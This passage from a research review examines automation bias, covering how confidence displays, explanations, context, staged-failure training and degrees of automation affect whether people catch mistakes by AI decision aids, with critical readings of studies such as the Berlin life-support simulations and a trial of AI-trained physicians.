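People who worked without the model scored 78.0%. Only the groups that saw a confidence score or the model's accuracy on similar people did significantly better.

Participants followed the figures even when they were misleading, rejecting more of the model's mistakes when the figure was low and accepting more when it was misleadingly high. These effects partly cancelled out, and neither display significantly reduced how often people followed wrong predictions overall. For the participant in the table, showing accuracy on similar people adds about 1.5 right answers in 40 cases, and more than three-quarters of that gain comes from accepting right predictions. The researchers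 chose the even split between low and high figures, so a display that predicted mistakes better would presumably prevent more commission errors.

Showing participants the system's accuracy on similar people worked no better than showing an ordinary confidence score, perhaps because they used both in the same way. They saw a percentage but not what made the people similar, because the researchers feared that showing each person's path through the decision tree would overwhelm participants. They therefore could not have learned a rule such as "it does badly on self-employed people over 60", so the experiment is weak evidence about describing failure conditions in words.

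### Failures that stay hidden

Developers can describe only the failures they have found, and current methods miss many. Mozannar and colleagues tested their algorithm on simulated AI systems and simulated people in which they had planted weak regions. On a scale where 1 means it recovered the regions perfectly and 0 means it did no better than chance, the algorithm scored 0.02 for road images, 0.07 for everyday photographs and 0.17 for exam questions. Rival methods scored between 0.01 and 0.11. On a measure that does not correct for chance, the algorithm scored between 0.24 and 0.53.

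An undiscovered failure is more dangerous if operators read the absence of a warning as a sign of safety. Greater reliance on unmarked items was harmless in Cabrera's experiment because the researchers had made the AI right on 95% of them. Developers could reduce the danger by listing the conditions they have tested as well as those in which the system failed. A doctor would then know whether the program had done well on pregnant patients or had never been tested on them.

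A correct description of when a system fails doesn't help operators who can't tell when it applies. Mozannar and colleagues gave all their participants a card listing a traffic-light detector's accuracy under different conditions. It was 90% for images with more than five traffic lights, 62% for those with one to four, and 86% for those with none. But participants were using the detector to find out whether there were any traffic lights, so they couldn't tell which figure applied. The card also listed conditions they could see, such as daytime or overcast weather (75%) and an absence of cars (83%), but accuracy in these was close to the overall 78%. The detector's accuracy when it reported no light would have been more useful, since participants could always see its answer.

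Operators and systems may also have different information. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who knows that a patient is not taking prescribed medicine, while the AI has more recent test results. The AI's mistakes will look random to the doctor if they depend on a trend in those results that the doctor hasn't seen. Software could mark the affected cases automatically, but not when the cause is missing from the records, as with the untaken medicine. In those cases, the doctor is better able than the developer to notice the problem.

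The conditions in which a system fails also change when developers update it. Suppose a program is right in 90 of 100 cases, and an operator recognises the other ten and decides them alone, getting eight right. Together they get 98 right. An update then fixes eight of the program's ten mistakes but introduces five new ones, raising its accuracy to 93%. If the operator carries on as before, together they get only 93 right (85 + 8). The operator has learned not to check the cases where the new mistakes occur, and was already deciding the cases that the update fixed.

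Bansal and colleagues report from earlier work that a more accurate update can make people's decisions worse in this way. They recommend training each new version to avoid mistakes in cases the old version got right. Cabrera and colleagues suggest sending new descriptions with every update, which would require developers to search for the boundary again and operators to unlearn the old one.

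## Showing the reasons and data behind a recommendation

An operator who can see the reasons for a recommendation, or the facts of the case, might catch a mistake that developers missed in testing.

Suppose a program reads a chest X-ray and recommends treatment for pneumonia. An explanation of its reasoning might highlight the part of the image that most affected the diagnosis. A display of the situation might instead show the patient's temperature, medical history and earlier X-rays, which Srivastava and Feigh call context. The highlighting would expose an error if it fell on a metal marker at the edge of the image. The medical history would expose a different error if it showed that a surgeon had removed part of the lung, which would explain the shadow the program had diagnosed as pneumonia. The doctor has to assess the program's reasoning to use the highlighting, but can use the history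 by assessing the patient, as doctors ordinarily do.

### How an explanation can persuade

To make one common kind of heatmap, software covers a small patch of the image, runs the model again and records how much the score for its chosen answer changes:

importance = |score with the whole image − score with the patch covered|

The software repeats this across the image and colours the patches that most affected the answer. The resulting heatmap doesn't show whether the model interpreted those patches correctly, so a heatmap centred on a harmless scar can look just like one centred on a tumour.

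Language models can explain their answers in sentences that are easy to read but may not describe how the model reached the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (whether it seems coherent to people) from its faithfulness (whether it reflects how the model decided). A plausible but unfaithful explanation can give people unjustified confidence.

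An explanation helps an operator catch errors only if it tends to be less convincing when the recommendation is wrong. If a system is right 80% of the time, the odds that a recommendation is right are 4 to 1. Suppose the operator finds the explanations convincing for 90% of right recommendations and 30% of wrong ones. A convincing explanation then raises the odds to 12 to 1 (4 × 0.9/0.3), and an unconvincing one lowers them to 4 to 7 (4 × 0.1/0.7), which is a good reason to look again. But if the explanations are convincing for 85% of wrong recommendations, a convincing explanation raises the odds only to about 4.2 to 1, which doesn't justify feeling much surer.

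In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. They argued that earlier experiments could not show this, because the AI was far more accurate than the people using it. In one of those experiments, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. In such a task, explanations could raise accuracy just by making people follow the AI more often.

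Bansal's group therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Online workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law-school admission test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. Some workers saw its recommendation with a confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted text in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions. Each condition had about 100 people, who learned after every review whether they had been right.

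Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer. But on the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations did make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

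Book reviews were an exception, with explanations improving accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily judge most of these reviews alone, so the AI's mistakes were obvious. The paper reports no significance tests for the results split by right and wrong advice, so the pattern and the exception are both less certain than the overall finding.

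Few people seem to have used the explanations to check the AI. Of the 409 participants who described how they had used it, only 17 mentioned using explanations to check its reasoning, while 29 said they had used them to read faster. Replacing the computer's highlighting with phrases chosen by a person did not significantly improve accuracy either.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a similar pattern when 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI's help. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% but did not help people override wrong advice. Some participants also saw the separate assessments the AI had made from the car's photographs and its specifications. When the two assessments agreed, these participants followed the AI more often than the others did, whether it was right or wrong.

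The researchers set the AI to be right 75% of the time whether or not its assessments agreed, so agreement was no evidence of accuracy. Participants treated it as evidence anyway, which may well be sensible with real systems, where agreement between sources often does indicate accuracy. But seeing the assessments disagree did not change their decisions, even though that is when a designer would most want them to take extra care.

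### More confidence without more accuracy

An explanation can also make people surer of an answer without improving it. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 master's students visual puzzles that asked them to choose the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. Students first answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a heatmap or a few sentences from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older language model.

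| Stage | Right answers | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved students' accuracy, while the explanation raised only their confidence. The paper's breakdown of 206 trials implies that the AI was right in only 108 of them (52%), so students would have gained little by following it more often. The researchers had told them it was right about 76% of the time, a figure that combined results from other tests and makes the students' scores look like a failure to take good advice.

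The experiment had so few students that it could have missed a modest benefit from explanations. People who have already answered twice may also be reluctant to change their minds again. But a second experiment, in which each of 100 students answered only once per puzzle, produced a similar result. Students were right 24.6% of the time alone and 53.5% to 60.5% of the time with the AI. Adding a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probabilities made no significant difference.

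### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a reason for such disappointing results. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and that most of the explanations in earlier experiments took about as much effort to check as the task itself. In a simple version of this argument, a check is worth making when:

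*e* × *d* × *B* > *c*

Here *e* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *d* the chance that a check leads to the right answer, *B* the benefit of being right and *c* the effort of checking. A good explanation can raise *d* or lower *c*.

The researchers tested the idea with mazes. Participants had to decide which of four exits was the real one, with advice from a simulated AI that was usually right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the AI's chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall, so people could check the answer by following the line, which is much quicker than solving a large maze.

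| What the experiment varied | Effect on how often people followed wrong advice |
|---|---|
| Size of the maze | Highlighting the path reduced it in 50 × 50 mazes, but not in 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 ones |
| Form of the explanation | Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation |
| Visibility of the mistake | It fell to 0% when the path turned blue after crossing a wall (15 people) |
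| Bonus for a right answer | It was lower at 50 cents than at one cent |

Beck and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent effect of bonus pay, but the size of the bonus may matter. If one recommendation in five is wrong and a check always finds the right answer, checking a recommendation raises pay by an average of ten cents when a right answer earns 50 cents, but by only a fifth of a cent when it earns one cent.

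The maze experiments are good evidence that explanations can reduce commission errors, but a path through a maze is an unusually good explanation, because anyone who follows it to the end knows whether the answer is right. A heatmap on an X-ray doesn't show whether a shadow is cancer. The 0% result is even harder to reproduce in practice, because software that could detect its own path crossing a wall could withhold the recommendation. The findings are most relevant where operators can check part of the reasoning against something outside the system. For example, if a fault-finding program names the pressure reading that led to its diagnosis, a technician can look at the gauge.

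Cohen and colleagues found a large benefit when they moved from visual puzzles to LSAT questions, with 80 students and an AI that was right on six of the ten questions:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
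| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the language model's explanations followed more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. This may be partly because the explanations were easier to check. A reader can compare a written argument directly with a written question, but has to translate a written argument about shapes back into a picture.

That can't be the whole reason, because the human expert's written explanations helped much less, and Bansal and colleagues found no overall benefit from the same kind of explanation. The language model's arguments may have been clearer, or their flaws easier to see. Each group had only 20 students. The paper prints the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for correcting wrong answers, so one of the two is probably a misprint. Even with the best explanations, students left more than half of the AI's mistakes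 uncorrected.

### Explaining why the system is unsure

A confidence score shows how sure a system is, but not why. Knowing the reason for its doubt could help the operator check with less effort by pointing to the weak part of the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 208 people and eight factual claims. For each claim, participants saw an AI's verdict of true or false and its certainty, and could open two documents it had based the verdict on. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

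One group also saw an explanation of the verdict. A second saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which showed where the evidence agreed or conflicted. The third group saw text that only repeated the verdict and the certainty score.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
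| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The kind of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used right or wrong verdicts. Some participants found the explanations of uncertainty confusing. For example, the explanation for the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as people had spent building it cited the same headline as a reason to be both more and less certain that the claim was false. A clearer explanation might have worked better.

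Both kinds of explanation reduced the number of people who opened all the evidence, which resembles what Villavicencio and colleagues found when they displayed uncertainty for each step of a medical answer. People who had explanations did not use wrong verdicts significantly more often, so the explanations may have summarized the evidence adequately. But with only four wrong verdicts per person, the experiment was a weak test of whether explanations made people careless.

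Participants said they had used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. But every group could open the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much it improved their decisions.

### Showing the situation

Experts may find data more useful than explanations. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, point out that people who know a field well can often decide from the raw data, so they depend less on reasons for individual recommendations. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute many of the contradictory findings on explanations to unclear task descriptions and too little testing with the intended users.

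Srivastava and Feigh directly compared context with explanations, using data from 180 people recruited online. Participants played a commander in orbit around Mars who had to decide whether to land a probe or abort. Six charts described the planned descent, including its speed, heating and acceleration, with shading for safe, risky and dangerous values. Participants made an initial decision, saw the recommendation of an "AI Mission Computer", and then made a final decision. Each person judged ten landings without finding out whether their decisions had been right.

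The researchers had scripted the recommendations to be right 60% of the time and to fail in particular weather, which they did not reveal to participants. There were four conditions:

| Condition | What participants saw besides the charts and the recommendation |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing |
| Context | Three screens, before the charts, showing satellite positions, dust storms and the angle of entry |
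| Explanation | One sentence, with the recommendation, citing two or three charts as the reason for it |
| Both | The three screens and the sentence |

Participants made the correct decision about 70% of the time in the baseline condition and about 80% of the time in the other three. All three were significantly better than the baseline, but not significantly different from one another. Participants who had context or an explanation still agreed with roughly 40% of the wrong recommendations. If they made the correct decision 80% of the time, they must have followed about 93% of the correct recommendations.

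Participants' overall rate of agreement with the AI did not differ significantly between conditions (p = 0.11). This rate is a poor measure of their judgement, because a person could agree with the AI exactly 60% of the time and still accept many wrong recommendations.

Srivastava and Feigh also measured deference, which is how often participants who first disagreed with the AI switched to its recommendation. Deference was slightly higher with an explanation alone than with context alone or with both. The paper reports a p-value far below 0.0001, but its F statistic of 3.469, with 3 and 172 degrees of freedom, gives about 0.02. That is below the usual 0.05 threshold, but the test compares all four conditions together, so it does not show whether context and explanation differed from each other. Deference also includes switches to correct recommendations, so less of it does not necessarily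 mean less automation bias.

The baseline and context data came from earlier experiments, while the other two conditions were new, so differences between the people recruited each time could explain some of the results. The fairest comparison is between explanation alone and explanation with context, because the researchers randomly assigned people to these conditions in the same experiment. People deferred less when they had both, which suggests that context can weaken the persuasive effect of an explanation, although the paper reports no separate test of this difference.

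The content of the extra information may not explain all of the gain over the baseline. Baseline participants took about three seconds per landing, which is hardly long enough to read six charts, and participants in the other groups took longer. Those who saw context also had to judge whether conditions were safe or risky and were then shown the AI's own assessment of the conditions, which was always right, so they had a reliable second opinion as well as more data.

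The paper concludes that context helped people better understand when the AI failed, but it reports no separate figures for this. Context had a built-in advantage because the AI failed in particular weather, which only participants with context could see. The others could not have identified the error boundary, however good the explanations were. A designer could give operators similar context, for instance by showing technicians a sensor's temperature if a diagnostic program fails when the sensor overheats.

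The evidence that context helps is stronger, because the earlier experiments randomly assigned people to work with or without it. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) tested 90 people with an AI that was always right and another 90 with one that was right 60% of the time. Context improved participants' decisions before and after they saw the recommendation. The published version, *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, adds that context reduced over-reliance.

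However, professionals do not always use the context available to them. In *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without AI predictions and the patient's clinical history. Without AI, the history brought their assessments closer to a fully informed benchmark, especially in cases where the history mattered most. When the AI's prediction appeared alongside the history, assessments in those cases moved further from the benchmark.

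Radiologists can reasonably pay somewhat less attention to the history when they have AI assistance. If the image and the history are equally precise evidence, each should get half the weight. If AI doubles the precision of what the radiologist can learn from the image, the history should get a third. But the value that radiologists got from the history fell about 2.6 times as much as this kind of calculation could justify, and the loss affected all but the most skilled groups. Radiologists kept working actively but engaged less with the history, and their assessments stayed closer to the AI's. In the Mars experiments, participants studied the context and made a decision before they saw the recommendation, which may be why the context helped them.

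## Training operators on the system's failures

The radiologists in the INSEAD study made too little use of the patient's history when they could also see the AI's prediction. Training is meant to change such habits before operators start work. An instructor can tell trainees that the system sometimes fails and that they should check it, or have them practice with a version that fails. A warning takes a minute, while practice requires a simulator, staged faults and someone to point out what the trainee missed.

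Manzey and colleagues give a reason why experiencing failures might do more than a warning. Each time a system gives good advice, the operator's trust grows and checking seems less worthwhile. If the operator then checks less and nothing goes wrong, the habit of not checking gets stronger. Even one failure can have a large effect in the opposite direction. A warning at the start may lose its effect as the operator sees one correct recommendation after another.

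Trainers have to stage failures, because trainees are unlikely to see many by chance if the system is reliable. If it fails in one case in 100, a trainee who practises on 50 ordinary cases has about a 60% chance of seeing none.

### The Berlin simulation

Much of the evidence on staged failures comes from the Berlin Institute of Technology, where Manzey's students supervised a simulated life-support system. Its five subsystems control oxygen, pressure and other cabin conditions, and run by themselves until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. An automated aid then raises an alarm, diagnoses the fault and proposes what to do, including which repair to order. The right repair takes 60 seconds. If the operator orders the wrong one, the fault remains, and the operator has to control the subsystem by hand until the right repair is complete.

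The aid can fail by staying silent when something breaks or by naming the wrong fault. The researchers can therefore use clicks on the hidden readings to measure how closely each operator watched the system when there was no alarm and how thoroughly the operator checked a diagnosis before ordering a repair.

### Missed alarms

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used this simulation to compare a warning alone with a warning plus experience of failures. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who had not followed the procedure. In a four-hour session, the students learned to identify and manage faults by hand. On another day they learned to use the diagnostic aid, and the experimenters warned all of them that it could fail and told them to cross-check it.

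The students then practised on ten faults. For about half the students, the aid detected all ten. For the others, it missed two. To make sure these students noticed the missed alarms, the experimenters asked them to record every fault and gave them feedback after each 20-minute practice unit. The aid's diagnoses were correct for both groups.

In the test that followed, the students worked for 100 minutes and encountered 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth. The counts of missed alarms below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

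| | Warned only | Warned and met missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first fault without an alarm | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| Failed to notice the second fault without an alarm | 2 of 9 (22%) | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| Relevant readings opened before accepting a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

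The difference between the groups at the first missed alarm is larger than chance would be likely to produce, but its true size is very uncertain because there were so few people. The results are compatible with an error rate anywhere from 44% to 97% in the warned-only group and from 2% to 52% in the other group.

By the second missed alarm, the groups no longer differed. The students who had only been warned had apparently learned from the first one what the others had learned in training. This delay hardly matters in a simulator, but in a real control room the first missed alarm could cause an accident, so there is a good case for letting operators experience one in training.

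The missed alarms may not account for the whole effect. It is unclear from the paper whether the students who were only warned also recorded faults and received feedback. If they didn't, the extra attention to finding faults could have made the other group more watchful.

### The false diagnosis

Experience of missed alarms did not protect students from the false diagnosis at the end of the session. Of the 23 students, 17 (about 74%) followed it, with almost equal numbers in each group. By then the aid had already failed twice during the test for every student, and twice more in training for about half of them. The students seem to have concluded that its alarms were unreliable without becoming much more doubtful about its diagnoses.

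How thoroughly students had checked the earlier, correct diagnoses best predicted whether they would catch the false one. Over the first nine faults, those who later caught it had opened 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who later followed it. Neither how closely students watched the system between alarms nor how many faults they had missed made a difference.

About a fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis, only three or four people, had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong. They may have looked at the readings without taking them in, or taken them in and trusted the aid anyway. Unlike Manzey's group in later work, the experimenters did not question the students about what they had seen, so we can't tell from the logs which explanation is right.

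### False diagnoses as practice

In a companion experiment with 24 people, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested whether false diagnoses in training would help. According to Bahner and colleagues, all participants received a warning, and some also encountered false diagnoses while learning to use the aid. The participants who encountered them checked the aid's later diagnoses more thoroughly. But in an exploratory analysis, they did not look at the readings more often when there was no alarm.

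Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of the people in that experiment, or five of the 24, followed a false diagnosis. The training increased checking, but five errors are too few to show whether it prevented such errors.

The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, with 88 students, is a better test of that. According to an earlier report on it, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation* (2010), students had to pass a 45-minute test on handling faults without the aid before they could take part. The experimenters then gave them the same kind of warning as in the first experiment.

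The aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong for half the students and right for the other half. The aid then made either five or 20 correct diagnoses before giving everyone a wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that last diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier false diagnosis | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
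| One earlier false diagnosis | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

One bad diagnosis at the start cut commission errors by more than three-quarters. In the groups that then saw 20 correct diagnoses, it also raised the share of necessary readings that students opened from 92.0% to 97.4%. The extra checking did not take significantly longer. However, the estimated reduction in commission errors is based on only 11 errors, two by students who had seen the bad diagnosis at the start and nine by students who had not. If one more student who had seen it had followed the later false diagnosis, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant.

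The students also had good conditions for learning from the failure. Anyone who accepted the first false diagnosis would soon have seen that the repair had not worked, and the next failure came at most about two hours later. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that habits in real work develop over months and years. The experiment does not show whether one staged failure would still make an operator check diagnoses a year later.

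Results also vary widely between the Berlin experiments, even among students who were only warned beforehand. About three-quarters of these students followed the false diagnosis in Bahner's experiment, compared with 43% in Manzey's first experiment and 20% in Manzey's second. Manzey's students had to pass a test before taking part, which may have made them better at checking. With this much variation, the benefit of experience in one experiment is a poor guide to how many errors it would prevent elsewhere.

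### Why the lesson stays with one function

The Berlin experiments suggest that operators learn to doubt the function that failed, but not everything the aid does. Students who had experienced missed alarms watched the system more closely between alarms, and students who had experienced false diagnoses checked diagnoses more carefully.

This is an example of the specificity that Lee and See recommend, because operators' trust varies with the function they are using. It also limits the harm that practice with failures might do. Without it, one missed alarm might make operators suspicious of all the aid's advice, and they might start rejecting correct diagnoses. But specificity also means that a course on one kind of failure can leave operators unprepared for another.

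Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include failures of every automated function. By this reasoning, if a program for reading mammograms marks suspicious areas and then grades them, trainees should practise on cancers it did not mark as well as on marked areas with the wrong grade. Practice on wrong grades alone might not help them find unmarked cancers, which were the greater danger in the eye-tracking study of breast-screening readers.

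Bahner and colleagues note that their finding contradicts a 1996 study by Muir and Moray, in which distrust spread between separate functions of a system. They also describe a continuing debate about whether missed alarms in simple warning systems affect only how people behave when the system is silent, or also how they respond when it raises an alarm. Trainers therefore can't assume that operators' distrust will always stay limited to the function that failed.

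The failures in these experiments had no pattern for students to learn, whereas the onboarding course by Mozannar's group described the system's weak regions. Students could respond only by checking more of everything. That works in the spacecraft simulation because a few clicks are usually enough to prove a diagnosis right or wrong, but a radiologist who looks again at a faint shadow may be no surer than before. When checking is inconclusive, experiencing failures in training might lead operators to reject more good advice. Manzey and colleagues did not report whether the students who had experienced failures rejected more of the aid's correct diagnoses.

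### Explaining the errors people make

Instructors can also teach operators about their own tendencies. Skitka tested this with 144 students, some alone and others in pairs, on the tracking and gauge-monitoring task described earlier. All received the same basic warning about the aid as before, but Skitka varied how much their instructions required and explained. The aid later gave each person or pair six wrong instructions.

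| What the students learned | Wrong instructions followed (of 6) |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| They must check every instruction | 3.31 |
| They must check, and why people make omission and commission errors with such aids | 2.59 |

Explaining the errors cut commission errors by about a third compared with the usual instructions. Ordering people to check, without the explanation, made no significant difference, and neither did adding a second crew member or showing the word "Verify" on the screen with each instruction. The word appeared with both right and wrong instructions, so it could not help anyone tell which to doubt.

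The explanation told students to keep monitoring the system even when the aid was silent, but it had no effect on omission errors. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce. In Berlin, by contrast, experience of missed alarms sharply reduced omission errors at the first opportunity. People can apply a rule about checking each time an instruction appears, but nothing on the screen reminds them of the rule during a long quiet period. Having experienced a missed alarm may give them a stronger reason to keep looking. This comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments used different tasks and different people.

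### Doctors trained in AI

Training can also cover a whole class of systems, as the West Point cadets' education did, instead of one system's failures. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course taught what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

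Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half the doctors received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

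| | Recommendations without errors | Errors in three of six recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the errors lowered the reasoning score by 14.0 percentage points and the accuracy of the first-choice diagnosis by 18.3 points. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the reasoning score in those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group chose to consult the model.

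Twenty hours of training evidently did not fully protect these doctors from bad advice. But every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the results can't show whether it helped. Untrained doctors might have done just as badly or much worse with the flawed recommendations.

The trial also had no group working without the model, so the 14-point gap isn't a clean measure of harm. Wrong recommendations sometimes misled the doctors who received them, but those doctors also went without the correct recommendations that the other group had. An earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, gives an idea of how much correct recommendations might help. Its 58 doctors, who had also received training in language models, scored 71.4% when they could use a model and 42.6% with conventional resources alone. The adjusted difference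 was 27.5 points.

Losing that much help on half the cases would lower the average score by about 14 points, the gap Qazi and colleagues found. The doctors with flawed recommendations may therefore have done no worse on those three cases than they would have without AI. The match could be a coincidence, since the two trials tested different doctors and may have used cases of different difficulty. But this possibility makes the result weaker evidence of automation bias than it first appears.

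In the earlier trial, the model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained doctors who used it. The doctors evidently did not use a lot of the model's good advice, so a course that only made them more suspicious of it could have lowered their scores further.

Shorter courses also lack comparison groups. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, followed by a practice case. The students ranked possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and then ranked them again. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate and 26 less accurate. Students who had done poorly before using the chatbot improved the most.

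Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. Hayden and colleagues recommend that teachers discuss such cases with students afterwards. This would give students feedback similar to that in the Berlin training, where students found out which faults they had missed.

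### Whether training can prevent automation bias

None of this training eliminated automation bias, which is consistent with the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent it. But both a staged false diagnosis and Skitka's explanation reduced commission errors enough to be useful. Manzey, who co-wrote the review, also co-wrote the Berlin studies. The 2012 paper by Manzey and colleagues cites the review to support its suggestion that designers of training take account of experience with failures. The review's conclusion was therefore probably not meant to imply that training is useless.

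The verdict is more persuasive for plain warnings. Reichenbach and colleagues report that between 20% and 75% of participants in the earlier Berlin studies followed a wrong diagnosis, and participants in the experiments described here had been warned beforehand. But the Berlin studies can't show that warnings have no effect, because they had no group that used the aid without a warning. Skitka came closer to testing this by comparing "can check" with "must check", and found no significant benefit from the stronger wording.

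Most of the evidence in favour of training comes from students who used an unfamiliar system for a few hours. Qazi's trial studied doctors, but their course covered AI in general, and the trial did not test whether practising with a system's mistakes would have helped them. The same researchers' later paper, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, describes a trial of a different remedy, behavioural prompts, with 72 doctors who had also received AI training.

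A direct test would randomly assign doctors to a course with staged errors or an equally long course without them, then measure some weeks later how often each group followed right and wrong recommendations. Many evaluations of courses for health workers are much less rigorous. In the studies listed by *Assessing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence education and training for healthcare workers*, a systematic review, organisers often relied on surveys before and after the course. Such surveys can show that doctors feel better prepared, but not that they will reject wrong recommendations. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine also gave the right answers on a questionnaire.

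## Interface choices that change trust and reliance

The interface affects every decision operators make with a system, while training depends on their remembering what they were taught. If a hospital had its doctors enter a diagnosis before a program showed its own, they would use the program differently even if they learned nothing about its weaknesses. Designers make such choices whether or not they are considering automation bias, because every system has to show its output in some form and at some moment, and give operators some way to reject it.

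### How much of the task the system does

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work a system can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a response and carrying it out. The degree of automation rises as the system takes on later stages or does more within a stage. A program that reports a leak in tank 2 has a lower degree of automation than one that also proposes closing valve 4. A program that closes the valve when the operator clicks "confirm" has a higher degree still.

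An operator who receives only the analysis, rather than a recommended response, has to work out the response and may notice in the process that something doesn't fit. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an early example from a 1992 flight-simulator study by Mosier's group. When an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, 75% complied, while only 25% of those with a traditional checklist made the same error.

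Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared two degrees of automation. They had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches, most with ice forming on the wing or the tail. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that recommended what to do about it. The displays were right 70% of the time.

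The pilots did worse with wrong information than with no aid. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), a project paper that Sarter co-wrote, gives stall rates of 30% without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. At 70% reliability, these rates imply that pilots with an aid stalled about 39% of the time (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), more often than pilots without one. The aid would have had to be right about 83% of the time to match the stall rate without an aid, assuming that pilots treated a more reliable aid the same way.

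Those stall rates combine results from the two displays. Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information was particularly harmful with the command display, and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. They suggest that status displays may be safer in high-risk work unless designers can assume perfect reliability. Bragg and colleagues make an exception for emergencies such as a stall, when pilots may have to respond immediately, even at the risk of doing the wrong thing.

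Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar pattern with simulated military command decisions. According to Manzey and colleagues, the 2007 study compared an aid that only organised information with three that supported the decision itself. Wrong advice reduced accuracy most when the aid recommended a single best decision.

The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues did not fit this pattern. The 42 students who had an aid for the simulated life-support system used one of three versions, with 14 students in each group:

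| What the aid did | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Average time to order the right repair |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed the fault | 6 of 14 (43%) | 28.3 seconds |
| Diagnosed it and listed the necessary actions | 7 of 14 (50%) | 28.5 seconds |
| Did both, then carried out the actions if the student confirmed | 5 of 14 (36%) | 20.9 seconds |

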